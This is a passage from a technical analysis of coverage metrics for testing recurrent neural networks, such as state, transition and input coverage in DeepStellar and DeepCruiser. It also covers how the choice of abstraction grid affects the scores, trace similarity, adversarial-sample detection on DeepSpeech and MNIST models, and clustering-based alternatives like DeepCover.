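Neither paper says which version its scores use, but a 2019 result for MNIST-LSTM at (3,10) shows that the score must have included cells beyond the grid's edges. Profiling reached about 632 of the grid's 1,000 cells, leaving about 368 unseen. Du and colleagues averaged each score over five runs. If only those 368 cells counted, the smallest nonzero average, from reaching one cell in one run, would be about 0.05%. One suite averaged 0.03% on 6-SBCov, which requires a larger denominator.

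DeepStellar's list of model sizes gives 26 to 28 seen cells for the four networks at (2,5), although that grid has only 25 cells. A likely cause is that the highest profiled value on a component lies exactly on the last cut, and the software puts it in the next interval. That could account for two extra cells, one per component, but not the three in a count of 28.

Increasing $n$ often lowers the score because more unseen cells are then included. In the example, 22 unseen cells lie within two steps of a seen one, counting cells beyond the edges. The tests still visit only one of them, so 2-SBCov is 1/22, about 5%. The number of nearby cells grows faster with $n$ when there are more components. With three components, one seen cell has 62 other cells within three steps and 376 within six. In the 2019 test-generation experiment, the highest scores were 2.00% on 3-SBCov and 0.75% on 6-SBCov.

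Such low scores are hard to interpret because some cells may be impossible to reach. If the recorded vector is an LSTM's output $h$, each of its numbers lies between −1 and 1, so an input can move it only so far along a principal component. A grid extended past that limit has cells that no test can cover. Du and colleagues describe the corner cases as "really hard to cover even by adversarial samples", but the scores would also be low if many of those cells were impossible to cover. The number of unseen cells reached is probably more useful to a tester than the percentage.

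### Basic transition coverage

Basic transition coverage (BTCov) does for moves what BSCov does for cells:

$$\text{BTCov}(T, M) = \frac{|\hat{\delta}_T \cap \hat{\delta}_M|}{|\hat{\delta}_M|}$$

where $\hat{\delta}_M$ is the set of moves seen in profiling and $\hat{\delta}_T$ is the set that the tests make. Profiling saw seven distinct moves. The tests make two of them, from (0,0) to (1,0) and from (1,0) to (1,1), so BTCov is 2/7, or 29%.

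BTCov is meant to check how the network's state changes over time, which BSCov leaves out. In the example, the tests reach (2,1) from (2,0), whereas training trace A reached it from (1,1). BSCov counts (2,1) as covered, but BTCov shows that the transition from (1,1) remains untested.

BTCov counts each transition separately. A test with the trace (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (2,1) makes three transitions seen in training and gets full credit for each, although no training input followed the whole path. A tester therefore can't tell from BTCov that the path is new. This is a limitation for speech, where earlier words can affect later output.

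According to both papers, BTCov subsumes BSCov, which means that any test suite with full BTCov also has full BSCov. This holds if every seen cell is part of at least one seen move, because a test that makes a move visits the cells at both ends. Only a training input with a single step could leave a cell without a move, and speech recordings and 28-row images have many steps.

This guarantee does not hold for partial scores. Suppose another suite has only one test, which repeats training trace B: (0,0), (1,0), (1,0), (1,1). The test makes three of the seven seen moves and visits three of the six seen cells.

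| Suite | BTCov | BSCov |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests 1 and 2 | 2/7 = 29% | 4/6 = 67% |
| Trace B alone | 3/7 = 43% | 3/6 = 50% |

The suite with the higher BTCov has the lower BSCov. Since real suites almost never reach 100% on a fine grid, a tester who wants both kinds of coverage has to measure both. Du and colleagues recommend combining state and transition measures, even though one subsumes the other.

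### New moves between familiar cells

Test 1 ends with the network staying in (1,1) for a second step. In a speech recogniser, this might happen when someone draws out a vowel. During profiling, the network visited (1,1) three times but never stayed there, so the transition from (1,1) to itself is new.

No measure in either paper gives credit for the new move in test 1. BTCov and its weighted version count only moves seen in profiling, the state measures have already counted (1,1), and boundary coverage requires an unseen cell. The two measures from 2018 that take the input into account, described below, don't count the move as new either. Test 2 also makes two new moves, into and out of (2,0), but boundary coverage does count that cell.

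This seems a significant gap. Du and colleagues want tests to explore unseen behaviour, and in a recurrent network that can include a new transition between two states already seen in training.

The gap probably exists because there is no meaningful denominator. MNIST-LSTM at (3,10) has 632 seen cells, which form 632 × 632 = 399,424 ordered pairs. Profiling recorded 6,186 moves, or about 1.5% of the pairs. Many of the others must be impossible, because a hidden state often changes little in one step and can't jump across the grid, but nobody knows how many. A percentage of all the pairs would therefore be tiny and mean little. A tester could still count the new moves or inspect the inputs that cause them.

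### Weighted transition coverage

Weighted transition coverage (WTCov) gives each seen move a weight:

$$\text{WTCov}(T, M) = \frac{\sum_{(\hat{s}, \hat{s}') \in \hat{\delta}_T \cap \hat{\delta}_M} w(\hat{s}, \hat{s}')}{\sum_{(\hat{s}, \hat{s}') \in \hat{\delta}_M} w(\hat{s}, \hat{s}')}$$

The 2019 paper describes the weight as the "relative frequency of each transition" and uses the Markov chain's transition probability by default. In the example, the tests make two seen moves, each with probability 2/3, so the numerator is 4/3. Four cells have recorded moves out, and the probabilities out of each cell add up to 1, so the denominator is 4. WTCov is therefore 1/3.

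Because the weights are probabilities, every cell with a recorded move out contributes exactly 1 to the denominator, however rarely the network visits it. For example, the single recorded move out of (0,1) has probability 1, so it weighs more than the move from (0,0) to (1,0), which profiling recorded twice. WTCov is therefore the average, over these cells, of the share of each cell's recorded moves out that the tests also make.

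That differs from weighting each move by its share of all recorded moves, which would be the natural counterpart of WSCov. With that weighting, the score would be 4/9, or 44%, because the tests' two seen moves account for four of the nine recorded moves.

The published scores probably use these overall shares, not the probabilities. A test can make moves only out of cells it visits, so if the weights were probabilities, WTCov couldn't exceed the number of visited cells divided by the number of seen cells that have a way out. For DeepSpeech 0.1.1 at (6,20), 100 recordings visited 1.7% of the 1,373,236 seen cells, or about 23,000. A seen cell lacks a way out only if a profiling recording ended there. Profiling used 193,284 recordings, so at least 1,179,952 seen cells have a way out. WTCov could then be at most about 2%, but the published value is 5.1%.

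Overall shares would allow such a score. They also fit the paper's account of its experiments, where transitions with "high visiting frequency" get larger default weights. They are probably the best first choice for reproducing the results. With overall shares, WTCov has the same weakness as WSCov, in that a few common transitions make up most of the score.

### Input measures in DeepCruiser

Du and colleagues defined two further measures in 2018, when their model still sorted slices of input into groups. Input space coverage (ISCov) compares the groups that the network read in each cell during training with those that it reads there in the tests:

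$$\text{ISCov}(T, M) = \frac{\sum_{\hat{s} \in \hat{S}_T \cap \hat{S}_M} |\hat{\mathcal{X}}_T(\hat{s})|}{\sum_{\hat{s} \in \hat{S}_M} |\hat{\mathcal{X}}_M(\hat{s})|}$$

Here $\hat{\mathcal{X}}_M(\hat{s})$ is the set of input groups that the network read in cell $\hat{s}$ during profiling, and $\hat{\mathcal{X}}_T(\hat{s})$ is the corresponding set for the tests.

Suppose every slice in the example is loud except for one quiet slice at (0,0) in training trace C. Profiling then records five combinations: loud and quiet at (0,0), and loud at (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The two tests cover three of these, with loud slices at (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), so ISCov is 3/5, or 60%. Their slice at (2,0) doesn't count because the cell is unseen.

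A tester can use ISCov to find a familiar state that still lacks some kind of input, such as a quiet slice at (0,0). But the formula as printed can exceed 100%, because the numerator counts every group that the tests use in a seen cell, including groups that never occurred there in training. For example, a larger suite with loud, quiet and silent slices in each of (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) would score 9/5, or 180%, without visiting (0,1). Replacing $\hat{\mathcal{X}}_T(\hat{s})$ in the numerator with $B(\hat{s})$, the set of groups that occurred in cell $\hat{s}$ in both training and tests, fixes this. The larger suite then scores 4/5.

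ISCov also does not depend on which cell the network moves to next. Test 1 covers a loud slice at (1,1) even though the network stays there instead of moving to (2,1) or (1,2), as it did in training. Du and colleagues therefore call ISCov and BTCov incomparable, meaning that a full score on either does not ensure a full score on the other. A suite can try every kind of input in a cell and still miss one of the next cells, or it can reach every next cell without trying every kind of input.

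Weighted input coverage (WICov) combines the two ideas. For each seen cell and each kind of input in $B(\hat{s})$, it adds up the training probabilities of the next cells that the tests reached:

$$\text{WICov}(T, M) = \frac{\sum_{\hat{s} \in \hat{S}_T \cap \hat{S}_M} \sum_{\hat{x} \in B(\hat{s})} \sum_{\hat{s}' \in \hat{\sigma}_T(\hat{s})} \Pr{}_{\hat{x}}(\hat{s}, \hat{s}')}{\sum_{\hat{s} \in \hat{S}_M} |\hat{\mathcal{X}}_M(\hat{s})|}$$

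The paper doesn't define $\hat{\sigma}_T(\hat{s})$, but it's presumably the set of cells that the tests reached directly from $\hat{s}$. In the example, the loud slice at (0,0) adds 1, because in training it always led to (1,0). The loud slice at (1,0) adds 2/3 for the move to (1,1). The loud slice at (1,1) adds nothing, because it led back to (1,1). The total is 5/3 out of a possible 5, so WICov is 1/3. WICov can't exceed 100%, because the formula counts only kinds of input that also occurred in training.

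Du and colleagues call WICov stronger than both BTCov and ISCov. This holds if ISCov uses the corrected numerator, because a full WICov score requires every recorded next cell and every recorded kind of input in every seen cell.

WICov can still miss swapped transitions, because the set of next cells does not depend on the input. In training, a loud slice at (0,0) led to (1,0) and a quiet one to (0,1). If a faulty network did the reverse during testing, the tests would still reach both cells and use both kinds of input, so WICov would give full credit for (0,0). Tying each next cell to the input that led there would fix this.

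## How the size of the grid changes the result

Before measuring coverage, someone has to choose the grid's number of principal components $k$ and number of intervals per component $m$, because neither the network nor the tests determine them. In 2019, the same 100 recordings scored 68% on one grid and under 2% on another.

### From 26 states to 15.8 million

Du and colleagues built 13 models of each of their four networks in 2019. They used 5 to 80 intervals with two or three components, and 10 to 40 intervals with six. The table gives eight of the 13 configurations for the larger speech recogniser and for one digit classifier. A state here is a cell that profiling visited.

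| Configuration | Cells in the grid | DeepSpeech 0.1.1: states | Share of cells visited | Transitions per state | MNIST-LSTM: states | Transitions per state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2,5) | 25 | 26 | n/a | 7.2 | 28 | 5.8 |
| (2,80) | 6,400 | 4,700 | 73.4% | 156.0 | 4,719 | 22.4 |
| (3,10) | 1,000 | 595 | 59.5% | 22.9 | 632 | 9.8 |
| (3,40) | 64,000 | 26,154 | 40.9% | 94.9 | 21,458 | 6.0 |
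| (3,80) | 512,000 | 183,724 | 35.9% | 100.2 | 78,259 | 2.6 |
| (6,10) | 1,000,000 | 65,550 | 6.6% | 39.2 | 24,276 | 4.0 |
| (6,20) | 64 million | 1,373,236 | 2.1% | 16.8 | 110,325 | 1.7 |
| (6,40) | 4.1 billion | 15,804,002 | 0.4% | 2.4 | 194,765 | 1.1 |

On a coarse grid, the number of cells limits the number of states. At (3,10), all four networks have between 533 and 632 states, although their hidden states range in size from 128 to 4,096 numbers, so one can learn little about a network from the count. On a fine grid, the amount of profiling data is the limit. Going from (6,20) to (6,40) gives 64 times as many cells, but only 11.5 times as many states for DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and 1.8 times as many for MNIST-LSTM, because profiling did not record enough hidden states to fill more cells.

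Adding components enlarges the model faster than adding intervals does, but the resulting splits may be less meaningful. The hidden states vary less along the sixth component than along the first, perhaps much less, but the grid divides both ranges into the same number of intervals. A difference too small to matter along the first component can therefore move a hidden state several cells along the sixth. If the later components hold mostly noise, going from three to six components splits the cells mostly by noise.

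Two grids with similar numbers of states can have very different numbers of transitions. DeepSpeech 0.1.1 has 4,700 states and 733,007 transitions at (2,80), compared with 3,811 states and 179,925 transitions at (3,20). With 80 narrow intervals, one step of the network from a given cell can land in many different cells.

### When the model becomes a list of traces

A finite model is useful because it merges training traces that pass through the same cell and records the different cells they move to next. MNIST-LSTM has 9.8 transitions per state at (3,10), so a typical cell has about ten recorded successors. At (6,40) it has 1.1, so nearly every cell has one recorded successor, with a transition probability of 1. The model is then close to a list of the training traces, with a few places where two of them cross.

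When the grid is very fine, a new input adds to coverage only if it follows almost exactly the same path as a training input. State coverage and transition coverage also become nearly the same measure, because each cell has only one recorded transition out of it.

DeepSpeech 0.1.1 was still some way from this point in 2019, with 2.4 transitions per state at (6,40). Its ratio rises from 7.2 at (2,5) to about 100 at (3,80) as the grid gets finer, and falls only when cells become so small that few recordings share one. A tester could use that fall as a warning that the grid is too fine.

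When the grid for the digit network MNIST-GRU changes from (3,80) to (6,40), the number of states rises from 101,417 to 215,680, but the number of transitions rises by only 2%, from 218,765 to 223,505. This suggests that nearly every distinct move in the profile already has its own transition, and that there are only about 225,000 such moves. The 60,000 training images should give far more. Each image makes 27 moves from row to row, for a total of 1.62 million, and more than a million would remain even if a third were shared blank rows. A profile of about 10,000 images would fit the counts much better. Du and colleagues describe profiling all 60,000, so this is an inference from their counts, but anyone who tries to reproduce the digit models should check it.

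### One set of recordings, three scores

In 2019, Du and colleagues used three grids to measure the coverage of 100 correctly transcribed test recordings on DeepSpeech 0.1.1. The numbers of visited states in the table are the published percentages multiplied by the published state counts.

| Configuration | Seen states | States visited | BSCov | WSCov | BTCov |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
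| (3,10) | 595 | 404 | 67.9% | 99.7% | 23.5% |
| (6,10) | 65,550 | about 9,000 | 13.7% | 81.1% | 0.8% |
| (6,20) | 1,373,236 | about 23,000 | 1.7% | 22.9% | 0.1% |

The percentage falls by a factor of 40 while the number of visited states rises by a factor of nearly 60. The tests are identical in every row, so both changes come from the size of the grid. WSCov falls more slowly because the recordings reach the busiest cells first.

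The low score at (6,20) has a simple cause. The network is in one hidden state at each step, so a suite with $N$ steps in total can visit at most $N$ cells:

$$\text{BSCov}(T, M) \le \min\left(1, \frac{N}{|\hat{S}_M|}\right)$$

A test suite can't visit more states than it has steps. A suite of 100 MNIST images has 2,800 steps, 28 per image. At (3,10), that is more than enough to visit all 632 states of MNIST-LSTM. At (6,40), there are 194,765 states, so the suite can't cover more than about 1.4% of them, whichever images it contains. Transition coverage is already limited at (3,10), where there are 6,186 transitions. The suite can make at most 2,800 of them, so its BTCov can't exceed about 45%. The 100 images that Du and colleagues used scored 15%.

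The maximum possible coverage is less certain for speech, because the lengths of the 100 test recordings are unpublished. At (6,40), the 193,284 training recordings produced 38,324,511 distinct transitions, so they averaged at least 198 steps each. If the test recordings were of similar length, they had something over 20,000 steps in total, and they visited about 23,000 states. So 1.7% was probably near the highest coverage they could have reached, unless they were much longer than the training recordings.

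Covering every state at (6,40) would take at least 15.8 million steps, or about 80,000 recordings of 198 steps each, even if no two steps landed in the same cell. On a grid this fine, BSCov mostly measures how much audio the suite contains. Two suites of equal length would get almost the same score even if one had a hundred speakers and the other had ten.

The 2018 experiments show the same decline on DeepSpeech 0.3.0. With three components throughout, Du and colleagues gave 100 recordings to models with 10, 20, 50 and 100 intervals. BSCov was 26.1%, 20.1%, 12.3% and 5.5%, which corresponds to about 144, 660, 5,000 and 14,500 visited states. (These are the scores before a 12-hour run that generated further tests.)

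On grids labelled (3,10), 100 recordings scored 26.1% in 2018 and 67.9% in 2019. The networks were different, and the recordings may have been too. Scores are therefore hard to compare across networks, even when the grid configuration is reported.

### The coarse extreme

Very coarse grids fail in the opposite way, because coverage can stop rising after relatively few inputs. In 2019, Du and colleagues found that 100 ordinary test images covered 24 of MNIST-LSTM's 28 states (85.7%) at (2,5). They then added 10,000 adversarial images, all of which the network misclassified, but the score didn't change because none of them reached any of the four remaining states.

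The attacked images raised transition coverage from 57.1% to 85.3%. Even with cells this large, they made the network's state move between cells in ways that the ordinary images had not. A tester who looked only at BSCov would conclude that the attacked images had exercised nothing new.

The four missing states may not be worth much effort. At least three of the 28 states lie outside the grid, and a test may have to match or exceed the most extreme training inputs to reach them.

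### Trace similarity

A useful grid must lie between these extremes, and coverage scores alone can't locate it. Du and colleagues used trace similarity, which compares two inputs by the abstract states or transitions that they share. For inputs $x$ and $y$ the two versions are

$$\text{STSim}(x, y) = \frac{|\hat{S}_x \cap \hat{S}_y|}{|\hat{S}_x \cup \hat{S}_y|}, \qquad \text{TTSim}(x, y) = \frac{|\hat{\delta}_x \cap \hat{\delta}_y|}{|\hat{\delta}_x \cup \hat{\delta}_y|}$$

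where $\hat{S}_x$ is the set of states that $x$ visits and $\hat{\delta}_x$ is the set of transitions that it takes. This ratio, the size of the overlap divided by the size of the combined set, is the Jaccard index. It is 1 if the two sets are the same and 0 if they have nothing in common.

In the invented example, test 1 visits (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), and training trace A visits those three and (2,1). They share three of four states, so STSim is 0.75. Each makes three moves, and they share two of the four different moves, so TTSim is 0.5. For the recordings "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature", Du and colleagues found a state similarity of 0.71 and a transition similarity of 0.64 at (3,5).

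Both versions compare sets, so they ignore how long the network stays in a cell and how often it returns. The length of a recording still affects the similarity, because a long recording usually visits more cells than a short one. This lowers the similarity even if the long one visits every cell the short one does.

In 2018, Du and colleagues used the state version to compare their grids. They made 100 slightly altered versions of each of 100 test recordings and computed the similarity of every version to its original. With the (3,10) grid, more than 90% of the 10,000 values were 0.3 or higher, and more than 5% were between 0.9 and 1. With the (3,100) grid, more than 85% were between 0 and 0.1. They concluded that finer grids distinguish inputs better.

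That conclusion needs qualifying because the alterations were meant to be mild enough for a listener to hear the same words, and many of them may have left the transcript unchanged. When the transcript is unchanged, a grid on which the original and altered recordings share less than a tenth of their states separates inputs that the network treats alike. A grid with one hidden state per cell would give nearly every pair a similarity of 0, so the score would be uninformative. A tester needs a grid on which similarity falls when the network's answer changes and stays high when it doesn't.

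### Does similarity follow the transcript?

The 2019 experiments tested this more directly. For each speech network, Du and colleagues made 10,000 altered recordings from 100 originals by changing speed or volume, filtering out high or low frequencies, or adding noise. They then compared each trace similarity with the number of word errors between the two transcripts, counted as in WER but not divided by length.

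They summarised the relation with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the pairs rank by similarity with how they rank by transcript difference. It is −1 if higher similarity always goes with a smaller difference, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. A good grid should therefore give a strongly negative value.

| Configuration | DeepSpeech 0.1.1, states | DeepSpeech 0.1.1, transitions | DeepSpeech 0.3.0, states | DeepSpeech 0.3.0, transitions |
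| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2,5) | −0.25 | −0.28 | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| (2,40) | −0.37 | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.47 |
| (3,10) | −0.39 | −0.39 | −0.52 | −0.50 |
| (3,80) | −0.23 | −0.09 | −0.41 | −0.25 |
| (6,10) | −0.54 | −0.47 | −0.62 | −0.59 |
| (6,20) | −0.40 | −0.24 | −0.59 | −0.43 |
| (6,40) | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.40 | −0.13 |

The best grid for both recognisers is (6,10), and finer and coarser grids do worse. For DeepSpeech 0.1.1 with six components, state similarity has the strongest correlation in its column at $m = 10$ and almost none at $m = 40$. Transition similarity generally weakens sooner as the grid gets finer, presumably because two traces share a transition only if they agree on two cells in a row.

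The later components seem to carry some useful information, since a grid with six components and 10 intervals beat every grid with two or three components. But 10 was the smallest number of intervals that Du and colleagues tried with six components, and the correlations kept getting stronger as the number fell to 10. The best grid for these networks could therefore be one they did not test, such as (6,5) or (6,7).

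Du and colleagues report that every correlation is statistically significant. With 10,000 pairs, even a correlation of −0.06 is significant, so significance doesn't help in choosing a grid. The pairs also come from only 100 originals, so they aren't fully independent. Part of any correlation must come from the strength of the alteration, because heavier noise changes both the trace and the transcript. A simple measure of how much the sound changed might therefore correlate with the change in the transcript too, but Du and colleagues don't include such a baseline.

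For the digit networks, an answer either changes or doesn't, so Du and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney $U$ test. It compares every correctly classified image with every adversarial image and counts how often the correctly classified one is more similar to its original. On this measure, (3,5) was the best grid for both networks, for states and for transitions. MNIST-LSTM has 109 states at (3,5), while DeepSpeech 0.1.1 has 65,550 at its own best grid.

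The published $U$ values are hard to use for anything except ranking the grids. Two groups of 10,000 images form 100 million pairs, so $U$ can't exceed 100 million, but the published values run from 189 million to 311 million. Either the groups or the calculation must have differed from what the paper describes. Without the true number of pairs, nobody can convert $U$ into the share of pairs in the right order.

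### Detecting adversarial samples

Du and colleagues also used trace similarity to detect adversarial samples as they arrive, which gives a second test of each grid. Their detector compares the input's trace with those of reference samples that should get the same answer. For speech, the reference is a text-to-speech reading of the command the network transcribed. Its trace should be fairly similar to the recording's if the recording really contained that command. For digits, the references are 50 training images of the digit the network reported. The detector averages the similarities and passes the result to a simple linear classifier.

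The speech experiment used 1,100 ordinary recordings and 1,100 adversarial ones, made from 100 recordings and 11 target commands. The attacks took 12 days on four graphics processors. Du and colleagues trained the detector on eight of the commands and tested it on the other three, so it couldn't succeed by memorising the target phrases. They attacked only DeepSpeech 0.1.1 because their attack tool did not work with version 0.3.0.

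The results are AUROC values, or areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of attacks that a detector catches against the share of ordinary inputs that it flags by mistake, as its threshold varies. The area equals the chance that the detector rates a random adversarial sample as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, with ties counting half. For example, if two adversarial recordings have similarities of 0.2 and 0.5 to their references, and two ordinary recordings have 0.4 and 0.8, the adversarial recording is less similar in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

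| Configuration | DeepSpeech 0.1.1, states | DeepSpeech 0.1.1, transitions | MNIST-LSTM, states, FGSM attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2,5) | 49.78% | 67.67% | 77.97% |
| (2,40) | 81.00% | 50.00% | 79.95% |
| (3,5) | 69.41% | 85.40% | 86.95% |
| (3,10) | 89.26% | 85.19% | 90.05% |
| (3,20) | 85.25% | 50.00% | 89.40% |
| (3,40) | 50.49% | 50.00% | 90.56% |
| (3,80) | 50.00% | 50.00% | 96.63% |
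| (6,10) | 75.82% | 50.00% | 89.81% |
| (6,20) | 50.00% | 50.00% | 86.94% |
| (6,40) | 50.00% | 50.00% | 85.94% |

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is one of three image attacks that Du and colleagues tried. It shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error.

The speech detector's score on state similarity drops suddenly, from 85.25% at (3,20) to 50.49% at (3,40), which is no better than guessing. A score of exactly 50.00% suggests that the detector could no longer tell any two recordings apart. This would happen if almost no recording shared a cell with its synthetic reference, so that every similarity was close to 0.

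The (3,10) grid worked best for detection, while (6,10) gave the strongest correlation with transcripts on the same network. The correlation test compares a recording with an altered copy of itself, with the same speaker and nearly the same pace. The detector compares a human speaker with a synthetic voice, so it probably needs larger cells to find any overlap.

The digit results show the opposite pattern. MNIST-LSTM's best grid was (3,5) in the $U$ test but (3,80) for detecting FGSM, although the references there are also different images by different writers. The blank rows at the top of most images may explain this, because they give ordinary images and their references the same first hidden states. An attack that leaves faint marks in those rows shifts the states slightly, and only a fine grid puts the shifted states in different cells. The detector would then be detecting marks in the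 blank rows, which are weak evidence that the network misread the digit.

Duration could have a similar effect in speech. If a long recording is made to produce a short command, its reference is also short, and the difference in length alone lowers the Jaccard index. An ordinary recording and its reference contain the same words and are about the same length.

Either explanation would be easy to test with harmless alterations, such as faint noise that doesn't change the network's answer. Du and colleagues used unaltered test data as their ordinary samples, so the detector never had to distinguish harmless alterations from attacks. Until someone runs that test, the best figures, 89% for speech and 97% for digits, show only that the detector can distinguish attacked inputs from untouched ones, which is an easier task.

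They are also the best of 26 combinations of grid and similarity measure. A user has to pick a combination before seeing the results, preferably using separate data. Du and colleagues acknowledge in the companion paper on the software that detection depends on choosing a suitable abstract model. That paper repeats the AUROC figures to two decimal places but describes 5,000 adversarial samples per attack method, not 1,100 for speech and 9,000 for each image attack, so one of the two descriptions must be wrong.

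### Profiling size and outliers

Two testers who agree on $k$ and $m$ can still get different scores if they profile with different data. More profiling adds seen cells, which can raise or lower BSCov. In the invented example, the two tests visit four of six seen cells, so BSCov is 67%. If a fourth training input had passed through (0,2), there would be seven seen cells and the score would drop to 4/7, or 57%. If it had instead passed through (2,0), which test 2 visits, the score would rise to 5/7, or 71%. Then (2,0) would also stop counting towards boundary coverage, since it would no longer be a corner case.

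The number of recordings profiled should matter little on a coarse grid, where a modest profile already covers nearly every reachable cell, but a lot on a fine one. On the (6,40) grid, profiling DeepSpeech 0.1.1 found an average of 82 new states per recording, so a profile with half as many recordings would probably have missed millions of states.

In 2018, Du and colleagues listed their partial profile of DeepSpeech 0.3.0 as a threat to validity. They profiled the same network in 2019, on Common Voice alone, but the state counts in the two papers probably come from the same recorded states, so comparing them would not show the effect of profiling size. The count at (3,20) is exactly 3,291 in both papers, and the counts at (3,10) are 553 and 533, which looks like a typing error in one of them. Two different profiles would be unlikely to agree so closely.

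Outliers can also change the score, because they stretch the intervals. If all hidden states lie between −2 and 2 on each of three components, they can spread over 1,000 cells at (3,10). If one noisy recording then produces a state of 10 on every component, the ordinary states fit into four intervals per component, or 64 cells. The grid is still labelled (3,10), but it divides the network's normal range about as finely as a grid with $m$ = 4 would without the outlier.

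Ordinary tests would then score higher, because 64 cells are much easier to cover than 1,000. The noisy recording would add a few remote cells that ordinary tests never reach, but these would hardly change the total. A tester could avoid the problem by placing the outermost cuts at, for example, the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles of the profiled values and extending the end intervals to cover everything beyond them. But all extreme states on one side would then share an interval, and some of the most interesting tests may end up there.

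### Other ways to set the granularity

Applying the grid to language models still requires choosing $k$ and $m$. *LUNA* (2023) and *PoLLMgraph* (2024) both apply PCA and equal intervals to a language model's internal vectors, with clustering as an alternative to the grid. *LUNA* also combines neighbouring steps before it draws the grid, so that an abstract state retains some of the recent history that a single cell loses. This may help, but it gives the user one more setting to choose. *ReGA* (2025), which builds a Markov chain to guard language models against harmful requests, uses clusters.

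A more principled approach is to use an error measure to choose where the model needs detail. *Marble* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2020) does this for recurrent networks that classify text. It aims to estimate robustness, the chance that the network's output stays the same when someone swaps a word for a similar one. It starts with a single abstract state that contains every hidden state, and splits an abstract state only if the hidden states inside it differ too much in robustness.

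Du and colleagues give an example with three hidden states in one abstract state. When similar words replace the next word, the network outputs "positive" with probability 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 from these hidden states. The abstract state gets the average, 5/9. The mean squared error over both possible outputs is 4/81 (about 0.049). This exceeds the chosen threshold of 1/27 (about 0.037), so the method separates the third hidden state from the other two. It repeats this until no abstract state exceeds the threshold. Du and colleagues report that the resulting models were at most half the size of models split at random to the same accuracy.

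The user still has to choose a threshold, but unlike "ten intervals", it refers to an error in something the user cares about. Coverage would need a different target, perhaps the network's next output. Two hidden states that lead the recogniser to favour different letters would then belong in different abstract states, while two that differ only in ways that never affect the output could share one. *DeepSeer* (2023), a debugging tool built on DeepStellar's abstraction, measures how faithfully its abstract states represent the network, and it would be sensible to require a similar check for coverage models.

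*RNN-Test*, which *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) dates to 2022, measures coverage of hidden and cell states without a profile or any other knowledge from the training phase. Its scores therefore can't change with the profiling data, but it also can't distinguish states that the training data reached from states that it did not.

### What to report with a score

A BSCov of 68% means little without the grid configuration, the number of seen states and transitions, and the total number of steps in the test suite. The counts of seen states and transitions give the denominators and show whether the model is close to a list of traces. The number of steps limits how much the suite can cover. Rebuilding the grid also requires the profiling data, the upper and lower bounds of each component, the network version, and the choice of state vector.

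Scores on several grids are more informative than a score on one. Du and colleagues call the choice of configuration a major threat to the validity of their 2019 results, and they tried as many settings as their computers allowed. If suite A beats suite B at (3,5), (3,10) and (6,10), the ranking probably doesn't depend on where the cuts fall. If the order changes from grid to grid, coverage gives little reason to prefer either suite.

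Publishing a baseline would also help. A tester could draw ordinary recordings at random from data that the profile did not use, stop when they have as many steps as the suite, and measure their coverage on the same grid. Suppose the suite scores 1.7% at (6,20). If ordinary speech of the same length also scores 1.7%, the suite covers no more than a random sample does. If ordinary speech scores 0.9%, the suite reaches almost twice as many states for its length, which a reader could not tell from the 1.7% alone.

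## Clustering instead of a grid

A grid divides the space of hidden states at fixed intervals, regardless of where the states lie. Several later papers instead group nearby states into clusters and treat each cluster as an abstract state. *DeepCover*, by Pouria Golshanrad and Fathiyeh Faghih of the University of Tehran, develops this approach most fully for coverage and also proposes scores for choosing the number of clusters.

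### The case for clusters, and the cost

Suppose a component takes the values 0, 4.8, 4.9, 5.1, 5.2 and 10 during profiling. A grid with four equal intervals cuts at 2.5, 5 and 7.5, so it separates 4.9 from 5.1 even though they are almost the same. Three clusters would keep the four middle values together and give 0 and 10 a cluster each.

Golshanrad and Faghih object to the grid because it ignores such patterns. They also object to applying PCA before the grid, because it may discard other patterns. Du and colleagues explained in 2019 that they chose the grid because it needs little computation and is easy to adjust, whereas k-means and kernel methods scale badly to speech models.

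K-means, the method that *DeepCover* uses, needs the number of clusters $K$ in advance. It starts with $K$ points as centres, assigns every hidden state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats until the centres settle. This reduces the total squared distance between the states and their centres, known as inertia:

$$\text{Inertia} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \sum_{s \in C_j} \lVert s - c_j \rVert^2$$

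where $C_j$ is the $j$-th cluster and $c_j$ its centre.

The 2019 objection is strong for kernel methods and for models with many clusters, but weak for k-means with a few dozen clusters. The 2018 profile of DeepSpeech 0.3.0 had about 44 million hidden states of 2,048 numbers each. With $K = 25$ clusters, one round of k-means takes about 2.3 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds, although reading the 720 gigabytes of data takes longer. A tester could reduce both by fitting the centres on a random sample. With 65,550 clusters, as many as the (6,10) grid had states for DeepSpeech 0.1.1, each round takes about 2,600 times as much arithmetic. Kernel methods that compare every pair of states would need about a quadrillion comparisons.

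Unlike a grid, k-means can also produce different clusters each time it runs, because it usually starts from random centres. Anyone who wants to reproduce a coverage score therefore needs the final centres.

### When a test state founds a new cluster

The nearest-centre rule puts every possible hidden state in some cluster, however unusual the state is, so a model built this way would have no unseen region and therefore no corner cases. *DeepCover* adds a distance limit $r$ for each cluster on the margin, equal to the largest of the distances from the cluster's centre to its borders with neighbouring clusters. A test state that falls in the cluster but is farther than $r$ from the centre starts a new abstract state, whose width is also $r$.

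In the example above, the centres are 0, 5 and 10. The border between the last two is at 7.5, so $r$ is 2.5 for the cluster at 10. A test value of 12 belongs to that cluster, while 14 is more than 2.5 from the centre and is assigned a new state.

The limit depends on the neighbours, not on how widely the cluster's own training states spread. If the outer cluster held the training values 8, 9 and 13, its centre would still be 10, but 13 would lie 3 away, beyond the limit. A test that repeated the training input that produced 13 would then count as new behaviour.

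It is also unclear which clusters lie on the margin. The networks in the 2024 experiments had 64-dimensional hidden states, and surrounding a cluster in 64 dimensions takes at least 65 neighbours. All but one of the k-means models had 25 clusters or fewer, so all their clusters were marginal in the full space.

### Purity, richness, goodness and scale

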